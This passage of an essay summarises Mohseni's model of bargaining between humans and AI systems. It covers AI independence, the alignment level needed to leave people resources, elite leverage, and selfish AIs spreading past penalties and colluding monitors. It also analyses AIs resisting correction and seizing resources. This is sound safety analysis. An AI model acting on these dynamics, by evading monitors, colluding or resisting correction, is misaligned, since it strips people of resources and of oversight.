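It is also unclear why a company would pay to build a system that could keep its own wages. Guive suggests that companies would train AIs to want to hand over their earnings, or that the law could give the company a share. Filan objects that a company able to train AIs to want this could probably make them do whatever it wanted, in which case people would hardly need AI property rights to protect them. Guive answers that the first AIs may be easy to align, but later generations may drift from the goals their makers gave them.

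### How much an AI would have to need people

Salib and Goldstein ask whether humans and AI systems would fight. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. A bargain can prevent a fight and still leave people worse off than before, because people, like Nash's bargainers, may accept less than they used to have if refusing would be worse.

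The model has one unit of resources to divide between humans and an AI population that acts as a single party. It describes the AI by four quantities:

- Capability is how much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it does not need people at all.
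- The cost of conflict is the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- Alignment is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−s × x), where x is the share of resources that people hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, people need a fifth of the resources to match this pre-contact baseline, because 5 × 1/5 is 1.

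Suppose for now that the AI does not care about people and that conflict costs it nothing.

1. If it leaves people a share x and they cooperate, it produces its capability × (1 − x).
2. If it does without them, it produces its capability × its independence.
3. It gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than its independence. The most it will give up is therefore 1 minus its independence.
4. People need more than a fifth to end up better off than before, so its independence has to be below 0.8.

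Capability cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison. A very powerful AI could be a good trading partner if it still depended on people, while even a much weaker one would have no reason to trade if it did not need them. The table assumes that 5 per cent of resources is enough to keep people and their institutions productive.

| AI's independence | Largest share it would give up | Human welfare at that share (before AI = 100) |
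|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 145 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62 |
| 1 | none | no deal |

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit for the most powerful systems, but in the model it arrives sooner. At an independence of 0.9, people still do something useful and both sides may prefer trade to conflict, yet even the best deal leaves people worse off than before AI. Competition among AIs for human partners could raise people's share to the figures in the table, but no higher.

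People may also get much less than the table allows. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer only the least that people would accept or the least that would keep them productive, whichever was more. If people would lose half of their earlier welfare in a conflict, they would accept a deal that left them with half, even from an AI that could do nothing without them. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 per cent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

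If the AI would lose output in a conflict, the most it will give up rises by the amount it would lose. When the AI is fully independent, people can keep the fifth they need only if it would lose more than a fifth of its maximum output by fighting them. Suppose people could destroy 30 units of output. An AI with a capability of 100 would lose 30 per cent of its maximum output, which is enough to protect them. At a capability of 1,000, it would lose only 3 per cent. To stay protected, people would have to increase the damage they could do as fast as the AI's productivity grew.

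### Who would have the leverage?

People as a whole could be indispensable to AI without any particular group having much leverage. Suppose an AI system needs someone to maintain its chip factories, the work is worth 20 units to it, and two countries could do it equally well. Without a deal, each country would have 5 units. If one asks for 12, the other can ask for 11, and they can keep undercutting each other until one accepts about 5. If they agreed to bargain together, they could ask for much more. A group's leverage depends on whether the AI can get the same thing elsewhere, as it did for striking dockers and miners.

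Control over chips and data centres would therefore protect the people who had it, and others only if those people chose to share the benefits. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92. When independence is 0.5, everyone else already needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs.

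The gap is that large because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni makes the two groups equal in both respects, the majority needs no alignment at that point either. But the original assumption seems reasonable if ordinary people can easily replace one another and the elite cannot be replaced. The majority would then have to hope that the elite cared about it, much as if it depended on an uncontrolled AI.

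### How much would the AI have to care?

A fully independent AI that has nothing to fear from people will leave them resources only if it gives some weight to their welfare. Such an AI has all the bargaining power, so it will give people more only as long as it values the gain in their welfare above the loss to its own goal.

At s = 5, when people have a fifth of the resources, a tiny extra amount raises their welfare at a rate of 5 ÷ e, or about 1.84. The same amount would advance the AI's own goal at a rate equal to its capability. The AI therefore lets people have more than a fifth only if

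alignment × 1.84 > (1 − alignment) × capability.

This means alignment must be above capability ÷ (capability + 1.84). The threshold is about 0.84 at a capability of 10 and about 0.98 at 100.

These numbers depend on the units. If we multiplied every measure of human welfare by ten, the threshold at a capability of 10 would fall to 0.35, although the AI would behave as before. A score of 0.84 therefore does not mean that an AI is 84 per cent of the way to being safe. In any fixed units, however, the threshold approaches 1 as capability grows, if everything else stays the same.

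The alignment would also have to last as developers copied and changed the systems. An AI that leaves people a fifth of its resources has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. If AIs spread in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones will take over unless penalties take more than a fifth of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch, the average loss is a quarter, which is enough. If they catch only 30 per cent, the average loss falls to 15 per cent and the selfish AIs spread faster than the others.

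Drawing the monitors from the AIs themselves would be risky, because selfish monitors would not report one another. If the monitors would catch half of the selfish AIs when nearly all AIs were honest, selfish AIs would escape detection often enough to take over once they exceeded a fifth of the population.

### Are people cheap to keep?

The need for near-perfect alignment depends on the assumption that AI goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if extra resources become more and more valuable to an AI, relative to their value to people, as the AI grows more capable. An AI trying to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another power station, but one trying to prove a single theorem would eventually have enough resources.

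The assumption fails if technology improves people's use of resources as fast as it improves the AI's. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 100 and s from 5 to 50. People can then live as well on a fiftieth of the resources as they did before AI, and the alignment threshold stays at 0.84. When Mohseni assumed that the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability, no combination of assumptions required near-perfect alignment. But an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to give up even a fiftieth.

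Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If people want only goods and services, an AI with limited goals could easily provide them. If it could achieve all its goals without interfering with what people had, they would be no worse off. But it could make them worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

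Humans may not be safe just because they cost little to support. Horses are fairly cheap to feed, but the United States lost most of its horses after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own the land they live on.

People may also want to be able to correct an AI. This is harder for the AI to grant, because correction could stop it from reaching its goal. In an extension of the model, an AI accepts correction only if its alignment is at least r ÷ (r + c), where r is the chance that people will correct it and c is the weight they give to having control, relative to a weight of 1 for the AI's goal. If c is 0.5, the AI needs an alignment of 0.17 when the chance of correction is 10 per cent and 0.5 when it is 50 per cent. Better oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, even if the AI's goals are limited. Barnett's argument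 is stronger for people's standard of living than for their say in what happens.

Developers may not be able to determine in advance whether AI goals will be insatiable. More resources help with nearly any open-ended goal, but developers might be able to build systems whose goals can be met with limited resources. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce but not eliminate those needs.

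### Would law be enough?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for people and AIs to accept the same law than to share values. People could then live on the income from what they own, like pensioners. AIs would not have to care about people, but somebody would have to enforce the law against the AIs. Mohseni replies that once people have no leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose attitude to people would matter, or a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment.

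Guive offers a third possibility, that AIs would enforce the law for their own benefit. Mohseni's main model treats the AIs as one party, so they have nothing to fear from one another. But the model can count the damage that a seizure would do to the AIs' own economy as a cost of conflict. A fully independent AI population would then leave people a fifth of the resources if taking it would reduce its output by more than a fifth. The same condition applied to the ten property owners, who lost by robbing one of the group only if output fell by more than the victim's share.

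Damage of this kind might not shrink as AIs became more capable. People can blow up a limited number of factories, but frightened AI investors could cut investment in proportion to the size of the economy. If people could live well on 2 per cent of the resources, an expected fall in output of just over 2 per cent would be enough to protect them. This makes Guive's mechanism more promising than trade or human threats once people have become useless to AI. It still depends on the AIs being separate owners who cannot easily tell that they are safe. Copies of one model might not act as separate owners, and they might easily tell that they are safe.

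Any protection people choose will be easier to arrange while AIs still need them. People could also halt AI development before it leaves them worse off. If the AI cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave when it is stronger, a halt might deprive both sides of a better future. In one of Mohseni's examples, such wasteful halts occur in 65 per cent of the possible futures when the AI has no alignment. The figure rises to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because the AI treats people so well at first that they have more to lose by letting development continue. It falls to zero only once alignment is slightly above 0.995. A binding promise could prevent these halts at any level of alignment, but someone would have to enforce it against an AI that might later outthink them.
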